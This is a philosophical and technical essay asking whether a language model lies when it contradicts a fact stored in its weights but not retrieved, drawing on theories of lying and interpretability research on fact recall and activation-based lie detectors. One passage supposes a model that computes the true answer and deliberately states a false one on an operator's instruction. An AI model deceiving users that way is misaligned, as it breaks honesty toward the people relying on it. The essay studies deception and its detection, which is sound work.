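# Whether a language model lies when it contradicts a fact it stores but did not retrieve

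## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, and in the process it learns many facts that it can repeat when asked. Some of its factual errors concern things it never learned. It also makes errors about facts it has stored, and it readily gives the true answer when the question comes in another form.

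Philosophers have argued about lies at least since Augustine wrote a treatise on them around 395, and nearly all of them think that whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. They have said much less about whether a liar must be thinking of the truth as she speaks or need only have it stored in memory. The answer may determine whether a language model lies when it contradicts a fact it stores but did not retrieve.

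Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, illustrate the problem with the rock band Oasis. A model may be able to tell a user where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester) and still fail when the user asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. In an invented extension of their example, the model completes "Oasis played their first gig at the" with "Boardwalk club", but when asked in a separate conversation who played their first gig at the Boardwalk, it answers that the Stone Roses did. Calderon and colleagues found that failures of recall were common even in models that had stored nearly every fact in the test.

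The question has only one right answer as Calderon and colleagues ask it, so the model's reply contradicts the stored fact. Otherwise both bands could have started out at the same club, and there would be no contradiction. Nothing about Oasis came up in the computation that led to the Stone Roses, so the model did not work out the right answer and then withhold it.

A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce the fact in at least one context resembling its training text, and it recalls the fact if it produces it in answer to a question. A fact is unretrieved if the model encodes it but did not compute it while producing a statement that contradicts it. The Oasis fact is unretrieved, and the question is whether the statement that contradicts it was a lie.

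### The traditional definition of lying

No definition of lying is universally accepted. Most writers either accept or argue against what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls the traditional definition. It has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, addresses it to another person, believes it is false, and intends that person to believe it is true.

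First, the speaker has to make a statement. A statement requires conventional signs, usually words, though a nod or a message in Morse code also count. Someone who wears a wig may deceive others about his hair, but he has not lied, because he has not stated anything.

Second, the speaker must believe the statement is false. Definitions differ on this point. The philosopher Thomas Carson, for example, thinks it is enough that the speaker does not believe the statement is true, or believes it is probably false. In this report, "the belief condition" refers to whatever a given definition requires of the speaker's beliefs, and "untruthfulness" refers to the conflict between what a speaker thinks and what she says.

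The belief condition separates lying from being wrong. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, but the enemy has none. If George does not believe his statement to be false, he is wrong but has not lied.

It also allows a true statement to be insincere. In Jean-Paul Sartre's short story "The Wall", set during the Spanish Civil War, Fascist guards question a condemned prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about the whereabouts of his comrade Ramon Gris. Ibbieta thinks that Gris is hiding with his cousins, so he tells the guards to look in the cemetery. Gris happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. On the traditional definition Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true. (Some philosophers add a requirement that the statement be false, and they would acquit him.)

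Third, the speaker has to make the statement to someone else, such as a general audience or whoever reads a tax return. A model replying to a user easily meets this condition, if it can make statements at all.

Fourth, the speaker must intend the other person to believe the statement. Philosophers dispute this condition the most. Suppose a witness at a violent criminal's trial gives false testimony so that the defendant's associates will not kill him, but does not intend anyone in the room to believe it. Many philosophers think he is still lying, so they reject the fourth condition.

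The Boardwalk reply is false, and it goes to a user. It is hard to tell whether it meets the belief condition, because the usual statements of that condition do not specify what kind of belief it requires. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* treats it as common ground that lying requires asserting something one disbelieves, but leaves open whether disbelieving a proposition means taking it to be false or merely not believing it true. To classify the Boardwalk reply, we also need to know whether the belief must be active when the speaker speaks.

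### Occurrent and dispositional belief

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely crosses his mind. When it does, he has an occurrent belief, one he is actively entertaining (some writers on lying say "active belief"). He still believes it while he is asleep or doing his accounts, but only dispositionally. A dispositional belief, or standing belief, is one that a person has stored, ready to guide thought and action, but is not currently entertaining.

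The distinction comes from a more general one between what a thing is prone to do and what it is doing. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is in bed, unlike "Corina is running a six-minute mile." But the first sentence is true only if there are conditions under which she would run a mile in six minutes.

A common picture of belief treats memory as a warehouse. A person believes something dispositionally if a representation of it is stored there, and occurrently while that representation is retrieved for use in reasoning or planning. When she turns to another topic, the occurrent belief ends and the dispositional one remains.

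A belief is normally used, though, as well as stored. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers think that beliefs play a key role in guiding action and serve as fixed points in deliberation. Someone who believes that it is raining, for example, tends to treat that as true wherever it bears on her reasoning. The Boardwalk case is awkward because one would expect the model to use a stored belief about the Boardwalk when asked who first played there, and it doesn't. Yet it uses the same belief, if it is one, without difficulty when the sentence starts with Oasis.

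Philosophers sometimes also call a belief "dispositional" when the mind contains no separate representation of it. For example, most people could derive at once that there are fewer than eleven planets from their belief that there are eight, but few have ever had reason to store it. "Implicit belief" is a less confusing name for such cases. The Oasis fact is not an implicit belief, because the model can reproduce it directly.

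### Where a model's facts are, and what it computes

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. In training, the model predicts the next word in many passages, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely. After training, the weights normally stay the same for every user and every question. Whatever the model has retained about Oasis is in these numbers, though not as a sentence that an engineer could look up.

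The model converts its input into numbers and runs them through a stack of layers, each of which uses its own weights to transform the previous layer's output. One run through the whole stack is a forward pass. It produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again, so a reply such as "the Stone Roses" takes several forward passes. The weights that encode the Oasis fact are present during all of them, whether or not they help retrieve the fact.

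Activations are the intermediate values that the layers compute. They differ with each input, so "Oasis played their first gig at the" and "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" produce different activations even though the weights are identical. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests that, roughly speaking, a neural network's occurrent attitudes would be in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. His example of a dispositional belief is that Paris is the capital of France, which he believes even when he is asleep. He suggests that "judgment" may be a better word than "belief" for the active state. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) divides a model's representations between weights and activations in the same way.

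If that is right, then in the Boardwalk case the Oasis fact was in the weights but did not reach the activations behind the reply. The case may still be hard to judge. The mapping is only a proposal about where beliefs would be if a model had any, and it does not show that the contents of the weights are beliefs.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the text or of the model's state. They collect labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive replies, record the model's activations on each, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, the formula multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds the products, and compares the sum with a threshold. Probes differ in which activations they use. Those in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for instance, distinguish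 lies from honest replies using activations averaged over all the tokens of the reply. An activation-based lie detector is one that calculates its verdict from activations, usually with a probe.

### What the question assumes

Asking whether the model lied makes sense only if models can assert things and have beliefs. This report assumes that they can do both, in some sense of the words, though philosophers dispute both claims.

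Whether a language model can assert anything depends on what it takes to state something. On a widely used account by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying, a speaker states something only if he believes that his words have a standard use that expresses it. He must also utter them to get his hearer to believe that he intended that use. It is far from obvious that a program choosing probable tokens has such a belief or aim. Under Andreas Stokke's definition of lying, which Viebahn discusses, the speaker says something and proposes to make it part of the common ground of the conversation. "The Stone Roses did" looks more like an assertion by that standard, although a critic could reply that proposing also requires intentions.

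*Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects as too simple the easiest argument that language models have beliefs. According to that argument, a model that correctly names the capital of France seems to know that the capital is Paris, and knowledge is a kind of belief, so the model has beliefs. But even if a model's internal states represent the world, they may not be beliefs. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, so a false belief is defective, and it takes further argument to show that any state of a language model is subject to that standard.

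Another objection starts from the philosopher Grace Helton's premise that a believer must be able to change her beliefs in response to strong counter-evidence. A model's weights do not change, however much evidence a user presents. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers a way to narrow this objection. A model's activations do respond to new evidence in the conversation, so Helton's argument could allow a model occurrent beliefs while denying it dispositional ones. The Oasis fact would then be a fixed representation that can guide what the model does but is not a belief.

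Others attribute beliefs more readily. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers theories of belief that make increasingly strong demands on the believer's internal structure, and finds that language agents, which are systems built around a language model, can have beliefs according to almost all of them. Dispositionalism is among the least demanding. Robert Stalnaker's version doesn't mention what the believer is made of. It defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

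One can also use the word "belief" without settling whether models really have beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether crediting a model with beliefs helps predict its outputs. The results are encouraging, but the paper concedes that a sceptic could accept them all and still deny that the model believes anything. Chalmers recommends less loaded terms where "belief" seems to presuppose a mind, since even people who doubt that AI systems have minds will often agree that these systems have models of the world. Readers with such doubts can take "belief" to refer only to a system's model of the world.

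The answer determines what counts as success for a lie detector. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a model as lying only if it knows that it is lying in the context where it does so. Some earlier work cited in the paper requires only that the model hold the contrary belief in some context. If an activation-based detector uses the computation behind "the Stone Roses" and classifies the reply as honest, it has missed a lie under the broader definition but is correct under the narrower one.

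## How a model can store a fact and fail to use it

We can tell little from the answer "The Stone Roses did" about how the model produced it. The model may never have learned who opened at the Boardwalk, or it may have had the right answer and lost it a few layers before the output. The difference matters if lying requires having the truth in mind, because the truth was present during the computation only in the second case.

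### Four causes of a false answer

The model may never have encoded the fact. If the club's history was rare in its training text, "the Stone Roses" could be a guess based on what it had learned about Manchester bands. In that case, the model would also fail to complete "Oasis played their first gig at the", and its reply would not contradict any fact it had stored.

The model may have encoded the fact and not computed it. The Oasis fact is then unretrieved, which is what the Boardwalk example supposes.

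The model may also compute the answer and then lose it. Activations in the middle layers favour "Oasis", but later layers favour "the Stone Roses" more strongly, and "Oasis" has a low probability by the time the program picks the next token.

Finally, the model may compute the answer and contradict it anyway. Suppose its operator has instructed it never to give Oasis credit for anything. It computes that the band was Oasis, and for that reason names another band. The false reply depends on the true answer, because the model would have named Blur if the band had been Blur. When a model merely loses the answer, its reply does not depend on that answer, since its later layers would have favoured the Stone Roses whatever the middle layers had computed.

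The user reads the same four words in every case, so telling the cases apart requires knowing how a model retrieves a stored fact to answer a question.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token of the text has a representation, a long list of numbers that every layer updates by addition:

x(new) = x(old) + a + m

Here x is the token's representation, a is what the layer's attention adds, and m is what its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP works on one token at a time, and researchers often describe it as a memory that, when its input matches a stored pattern, adds the information that goes with that pattern. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's representation into next-token probabilities. Stored information about Oasis can affect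 the next token only if it reaches that representation.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is Apple). For about 1,200 sentences that each model completed correctly, they disabled parts of the computation to see which parts the answer depended on.

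Geva and colleagues found that recall starts with the subject, here Beats Music. In the early layers, the MLPs add many facts about the subject to the representation of its last token, a process the researchers call enrichment. They observed this with the logit lens, which converts a representation from an earlier layer into a ranked list of tokens, as the model does at its final layer. GPT-2's list for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject. That share fell by about 88% when they switched off the early MLPs, but by less than 30% when they switched off attention.

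The rest of the sentence, "is owned by", specifies which of these facts to retrieve, and this information moves to the final token. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the matching fact from the subject's representation, a step called extraction. Before extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among some 50,000 tokens in the subject's representation, and afterwards it ranked first in what attention added. When the researchers blocked the final token from reading the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer dropped by up to 60%.

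In the Boardwalk case, the prompt "Oasis played their first gig at the" names the band. The early layers enrich the name with facts about the band, including the club, and attention extracts "Boardwalk". The question "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" names the club instead. The early layers may add Manchester, nightclubs and several local bands without adding Oasis, because training stored the link under the band's name. Attention would then be unable to extract "Oasis". Geva and colleagues did not test reversed questions, so this is a conjecture, but it would explain how a model can have a fact in its weights and never compute it.

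*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traces how individual facts enter the subject's representation, and finds that the layers involved are redundant. It also cites evidence that when the relation follows the subject, as in the Beats Music sentence, enrichment and extraction can also happen at the relation's tokens and at the final token. Failing to find Oasis in one layer at one token therefore doesn't show that the model never computed it.

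### When enrichment or extraction fails

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) extended Geva and colleagues' account of correct answers to incorrect ones. They gave Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J fill-in-the-blank questions from a set of about 80,000, and applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they counted enrichment as successful and attributed the error to extraction. Otherwise they attributed it to enrichment.

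By this test, extraction accounted for 77.9% of Llama-2's errors and 69.8% of Pythia's, but only 32.7% of GPT-J's. To check the division, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject and kept the noise that made the model prefer the right answer. They then reran the noisy version with single activations copied in from the original run, to see how each one changed that preference. The activations with the largest effect came from MLPs in the lower layers for enrichment errors, and from attention in the upper layers, just before the answer, for extraction errors. In extraction errors, the subject also tended to be more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one.

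The test for extraction errors, in which a model appears to compute the answer and then lose it, is lenient. An answer passes if it ranks in the top 1% of the vocabulary. For Llama-2 that is 320 tokens, and an answer ranked 300th is present only in a weak sense. But a low rank doesn't rule out recall. When GPT-2 went on to extract the right answer, that answer ranked around 1,000th in the subject's representation, though the two teams measured slightly different things. Computing a fact seems to be a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no answer on whether the model had the truth in mind is hard to give.

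Yu and colleagues did not separately test whether the model had encoded the fact, so the enrichment errors in their study include cases where the model never learned the fact as well as cases where it stored the fact but did not retrieve it.

A model can also answer wrongly when its recall runs normally but returns the wrong information. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago occur together so often in training text that the model recalls Chicago instead of his birthplace. To find such cases, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

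Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors on 12,293 questions. Internally, the associated errors resembled correct recall, with the same components mattering at the same stages. Part of this similarity follows from how the researchers sorted the errors, but it also held for components not used in the sorting. Methods that use a model's internal signals to tell errors from correct answers scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on associated errors and between 0.86 and 0.93 on the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

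The answer "The Stone Roses did" could easily be an associated error, since the Stone Roses are a famous Manchester band. The model would then have recalled something about Manchester music normally, with no sign of a conflict. Cheang and colleagues did not test whether their models had encoded the right answers, so it is unclear how many of the associated errors contradicted a stored fact.

### Measuring what a model stores and what it recalls

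Calderon and colleagues tested for this. They judged both storage and recall from the models' answers alone, because companies rarely release the weights of their strongest models. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and they gave it to 13 models. Each model answered every question eight times with thinking (text that a model generates for itself before it answers) and eight times without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the 13 models, graded the more than four million answers.

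A question's grade is the number of correct answers, c, divided by the number of correct and incorrect answers together:

g = c / (c + i)

Six correct answers and two incorrect ones give a grade of 0.75. Refusals and answers at the wrong level of detail don't affect the grade, and they made up less than 5% of the total.

On this definition, a model encodes a fact if it gets a grade above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that recreate the training text in which the fact probably appeared. One task is to continue the Wikipedia passage from just before the answer. The other is to answer a question that replaces the last sentence of the same passage. Calderon and colleagues did not allow thinking on either task, because a model that thinks might infer the fact from other facts.

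To know a fact, a model needs a grade above 0.5 on all four of a further set of questions. Two are direct, in the order of the original text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and two are reversed ("Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"). Each pair has one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in more natural wording. The results sort facts into five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
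|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The Oasis fact is a recall failure if the model keeps answering the reversed question incorrectly, and a case of recall with thinking if thinking lets it answer correctly.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, the strongest models failed to recall 25–33% of them (the paper also gives this range as 26–34%). With thinking, they still failed to recall 11–12%. Making a model larger mostly helped it store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

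Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Recall was also lower on reversed questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. The wording of the questions made no significant difference.

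When the researchers turned the reversed questions into multiple choice, the disadvantage disappeared. Nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well. Calderon and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the models have learned the link in both directions and fail only to recall it in one. A multiple-choice version of the Boardwalk question has to list Oasis among the options, and once the name is in the prompt, the model can start from Oasis and retrieve the club. The result shows that the model can recognise the answer, which it could do even if it had stored the fact in only one direction.

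With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. For facts they had not encoded, the paper gives a figure of 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. The questions require no chain of reasoning, so the researchers believe thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored. Thinking also cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from nine points to two.

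These failures bear on lying because they involve false statements by models that store the truth. The grade excludes refusals, so a model that fails to recall a fact has given at least as many false answers as true ones to some question about it. But the profiles describe facts, and an individual reply can be true or false. A model with a grade of 0.6 on every question about a fact knows it by this definition, yet four in ten of its graded answers are false.

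The more serious limit is that the evidence is behavioural. When GPT-5 misses a reversed question about an encoded fact, it may never have computed the right answer, or it may have computed it and then failed to output it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so the study's failure rates don't measure how often models contradict facts they have not retrieved. A correct answer with thinking doesn't show whether the model had retrieved the fact without thinking, because thinking adds new text and many more forward passes in which the model may retrieve the fact for the first time.

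Some apparent failures of recall aren't false statements. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 quiz questions that a model answered correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards, under marking that required an exact match. In 77.3% of cases, the problem was the form or length of the answer. A prompt with four worked examples recovered correct answers to 90% of the 300 questions. The marking by Calderon and colleagues is less prone to this problem because it looks for factual contradiction and sets aside answers that differ only in detail.

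### Correct answers in the activations

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the model's activations at the tokens that state the answer ("Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford"). They then had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer each quiz question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. On questions where the model was mostly wrong, or split between a right answer and a wrong one, this raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 points. They conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still repeatedly give an incorrect one.

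The probe can choose the right answer only if the model has produced it at least once, and it then reads activations from the run that produced that answer. In a run that produced a wrong answer, a low score means that the probe classified the answer as wrong. The model's activations could encode that the answer was wrong even if the model had not computed the right answer in that run.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a stricter test. They took about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and had three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters answer each one 1,000 times. If the right answer never came up, they added it to the list. They then paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher:

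K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

An outside score for an answer uses the probabilities the model gives to its output, such as the probability of producing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An inside score comes from a probe on the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if the inside score ranks answers better than any outside score.

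One test question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but a BMW engine has the same name, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Scoring answers by the probability of producing them put the right answer ahead in three pairs, scoring by the probability of "True" did so in five, and scoring with the probe did so in all eight.

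Over all the questions, the probe measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best outside score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, so it depends heavily on the model. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. (A later section of the paper, which also requires the model to give the answer a probability below 1%, has 7.2%.)

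This is strong evidence that models store more than they output, but much weaker evidence about what happens while they output something false. The researchers gave the probe activations from the model reading the question together with a candidate answer. Reading "Volvo Buses" may trigger recall of the stored fact, so the result doesn't show that the fact was already active when the model wrote "BMW". The multiple-choice questions had the same weakness. Calderon and colleagues themselves suggest that hidden knowledge may simply be knowledge that a model can recall only in the right context.

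A model can sometimes produce a stored fact it had failed to retrieve when given only the start of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers gave 16 open models only the first token of the right answer. In English, for answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while random or incorrect beginnings did not help. The models also continued a correct beginning more confidently than an equally likely incorrect one. Without the supplied token, however, they ranked their own wrong beginning higher. A model that can be corrected this way clearly stores the fact, but the experiment again supplies part of what the model had failed to compute.

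To show that a model computed the right answer and then lost it, researchers have to examine the same forward pass that produced the wrong output. The clearest recent examples come from tasks other than recalling facts. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) concerns classification, in which a model labels a new text after seeing a few labelled examples in its prompt. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens found the correct label almost 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11, even when the labels in the examples pulled the model towards a wrong one. By layer 14 this had fallen to zero, compared with 49% in a comparison condition. Swapping in activations at five layers closed 89.2% of the gap, so the evidence does not come from the logit lens alone.

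Something similar happens when models count the letters in a word. According to *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), probes detect information about the correct count in the activations, but later layers suppress it in favour of other answers. Most of the suppression comes from the MLP in the last layer, which removes about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability.

In both tasks the model works out the answer from text in its prompt, but it has to retrieve the Oasis fact from its weights. These experiments show that a transformer can compute a correct answer and override it within a few layers, but not how often this happens to stored facts. The closest evidence on that is still the lenient test by Yu and colleagues.

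The logit lens also has a limitation that affects most of this work. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that it shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model uses. A token that ranks first halfway through the model's layers may have no influence on the output, and information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens. The second problem is worse here because a fact's absence from the top tokens cannot establish that the model failed to retrieve it.

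A convincing case would need two tests on the same reply. The first would show that the model has encoded the Oasis fact. The second would show that the forward passes that produced "the Stone Roses" contain no sign of that fact, using a method that reliably finds it when the model does recall it. Calderon and colleagues ran the first kind of test, and Yu and colleagues ran a rough version of the second on different models and questions.

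## The view that a liar must have the truth in mind

Augustine wrote in *On Lying* that a liar has one thing in his mind and utters another. The liar's heart is "double" because it holds both what he knows or thinks to be true, which he keeps back, and what he says instead, which he knows or thinks to be false. Augustine was willing to call a person who says something false in good faith rash, and to blame him for believing what he should not have believed, but would not call him a liar, "because he has not a double heart when he utters it".

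In one of Augustine's examples, a man knows that robbers are waiting on a certain road and wants to keep a traveller off it. The traveller distrusts him and will believe the opposite of whatever he says, so the man says that the road has no robbers. Augustine was unsure whether this is a lie, since the man does not want to deceive anyone. But it is a clear case of a double thought, because nobody could choose that sentence for that reason without thinking of the robbers.

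It is harder to say whether Augustine believed every liar must think of the truth in this way. The Latin for the double thought in the Logic Museum's *De Mendacio* is *duplex cogitatio*, and *cogitatio* normally means thinking, which people do at particular times. Later in *On Lying* he discusses a "mouth" of the heart, where people approve what they go on to say aloud. Both passages suggest an active thought. But his verbs for the liar's attitude to the truth are *scit* and *putat*, "knows" and "thinks", and a person can know something while asleep. In the passage on the double heart, he contrasts liars with people who are wrong and does not consider a speaker who knows the truth but fails to think of it.

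In a 1982 German book on lying, Gabriel Falkenberg proposed that a speaker lied at a time t if and only if she asserted at t that something was so and, at t, actively believed that it was not. Jörg Meibauer, a linguist at the University of Mainz, adopted this definition. The word "actively" excludes merely stored belief, and because t appears in both clauses, the speaker must have the active belief at the time she makes the assertion.

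Meibauer has not always included the requirement. The standard definition in his lecture *Lügen* ("Lying") is that a liar asserts something she does not believe. This is looser because it mentions no time and includes a speaker with no opinion. In *On commitment to untruthful implicatures*, Meibauer (2023) prefers to define lying by what a speaker commits herself to. He draws on Bart Geurts's theory of communication, in which a speaker can have commitments she is unaware of. This relaxes what she must be aware of when she makes a claim, but it doesn't settle whether her belief that the claim is false must be active.

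Most other definitions of lying leave open whether the liar must have the truth in mind. Mahon, in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, quotes Gottlob Frege's remark that a liar asserts a thought "while" convinced of its falsity, but a person can be convinced of something for years without thinking about it. Shibles, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, called lying the "conscious expression of other than what we believe", where "conscious" describes the expression and perhaps not the belief. Freitag (2024), in *Lying and self-defeating prophecies*, notes the question of when a liar's disbelief must occur but sets it aside in a footnote. Anyone who insists on active belief therefore needs an argument, and the best one concerns forgetting.

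### The argument from forgetting

In an example from Meibauer's lecture, Barbie asks Ken how much money he has in the bank, and he says about 7,000 euros. He is wrong but not lying, because he doesn't know that he received another 2,000 euros two days earlier for his introduction to business studies.

Now suppose that Ken did know. He saw the payment yesterday and was pleased about it, but it has slipped his mind when Barbie asks. "Didn't they pay you for the book?" she says, and he corrects himself at once. The argument from forgetting goes like this:

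1. Ken does not lie when he says that he has about 7,000 euros.
2. At that moment he still has a stored belief that he has about 9,000.
3. So a speaker can assert something that contradicts her stored belief without lying.

This argument shows that an assertion and a contrary stored belief are not enough for a lie, but it doesn't yet show that a liar needs an active belief. Supporters of Falkenberg's definition propose active belief as the missing condition, though someone could accept the argument and propose a different one.

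Few people would call Ken a liar, and American law likewise does not treat forgetful witnesses as perjurers. In *United States v. Dunnigan* (1993), a defendant had denied under oath any part in a cocaine conspiracy, and the Supreme Court held that a judge may lengthen a defendant's sentence for perjury at her own trial. The Court defined perjury as false testimony on a material matter, given with the willful intent to testify falsely, "rather than as a result of confusion, mistake, or faulty memory".

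A witness in Ken's position has a faulty memory in this sense, but so does a witness who has lost the fact for good, and the Court had no reason to distinguish the two. It exempted both because they lack willful intent, which is a different reason from lacking an active belief. *Dunnigan* is good evidence that we should not treat forgetful speakers as liars, though it does little to establish why.

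Ken may not believe that he has 9,000 euros when he gives the wrong answer. He later recovers the right figure without consulting his bank, so the information must have been in his memory all along, but information in memory may not be a belief. Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous, would say so if anyone asked him, whereas Ken was asked about his money and gave the wrong answer. If a belief has to be ready to guide what a person says, perhaps Ken lost his for a minute and then regained it. The argument would then fail, because he would have had no stored belief for his statement to contradict.

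I find the reply to this fairly convincing in Ken's case.

A disposition can fail to show on one occasion without disappearing. If Corina trips at the start one morning, she is still someone who can run a six-minute mile. Ken relied on the payment when he ordered a sofa at breakfast, and he will rely on it again tonight, so it seems natural to say he believed in it throughout.

The reply gets weaker as the failures become more regular. Suppose Ken always says 7,000 when anyone asks for his balance, and always remembers the extra 2,000 when anyone asks about his book. It would be odd to insist that he believes he has 9,000 euros, because he seems never to have put the two facts together. A model that consistently gets the Boardwalk question wrong but completes the Oasis sentence is more like this version of Ken. That wouldn't undermine the active-belief requirement, since a model without even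 a stored belief can't meet it either. But supporters of the requirement couldn't then use the model as another example of forgetting.

### Whether Ken is innocent because he believes what he says

Another explanation of Ken's innocence is that he sincerely thinks he has 7,000 euros. Perhaps a speaker who believes what she says is not lying, even if she also has a contrary belief stored in memory, and even if that belief is active.

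Both explanations give the same verdict on Ken. To tell them apart, we need a speaker who can't recall the truth but doesn't believe what she says either. Suppose a music journalist knows where Oasis played their first gig, but her mind goes blank on live radio. To save face, she says firmly that it was the Haçienda, another Manchester club. On Falkenberg's definition she isn't lying, because she has no active belief that this is false. But she doesn't have Ken's excuse, since she doesn't believe what she said.

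The forgetful journalist's answer is certainly dishonest. It meets the looser definition in Meibauer's lecture, because she asserts something she does not believe. It also comes close to what he calls bullshitting, in which a speaker has a loose relation to the truth of what she says, hides this from her audience, and sounds more certain than she should. An ignorant journalist who made the same bluff would be dishonest in the same way and, it seems, to the same degree. This supports the active-belief view, because if stored beliefs mattered to lying, the forgotten fact should make the forgetful journalist worse than the ignorant one.

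A speaker may be able to lie while believing what she says. Freitag describes a lottery that a woman called Lottie can rig. If a second woman, Prophet, publicly predicts that a certain combination will not win, Lottie will make it win out of revenge. If Prophet keeps quiet, the draw will be random. Prophet knows all this and tries to make the prediction anyway. She has a severe speech impediment and expects to fail, so she believes that Lottie will not rig the draw and that the combination will lose. To her surprise, she succeeds. Freitag thinks that she has lied while believing what she said, because she knew that the prediction would be false if she made it.

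He concludes that a liar must believe her statement to be false on the condition that she makes it. The examples are contrived, and he says that his condition gives the same results as the usual one in ordinary cases. Ken can still say that he is innocent because he thinks his statement is true whether or not he makes it. So the rival explanation still works with a small change, and the case for active belief depends more on the journalist example than on Ken's.

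If the model gave the Boardwalk reply because it has a strong false association between the club and the Stone Roses, it resembles Ken. If "the Stone Roses" was only slightly more probable than several other bands' names, the model may not believe the answer in any sense, and it resembles the journalist. Only the active-belief requirement excuses the model in both cases.

### The practised liar

The main objection to the requirement is that people can lie without thinking. In another example from Meibauer's lecture, Don Draper of the television series *Mad Men* comes home at dawn after spending the night with another woman. He tells his wife Betty that he slept at the office after a late meeting. He has used the excuse before. Suppose that by the tenth time he says it as automatically as "Good morning", while thinking about breakfast. He is obviously lying, even though he has no active belief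 about where he was.

Supporters of the requirement can say that Don is lying because of what he did earlier. He once thought about where he had been and decided what to tell Betty, and he has been carrying out that decision ever since. We treat other kinds of responsibility the same way. We hold a drunk driver responsible for hitting someone, even if he was too drunk to judge the risk by then, because he could judge it when he started drinking.

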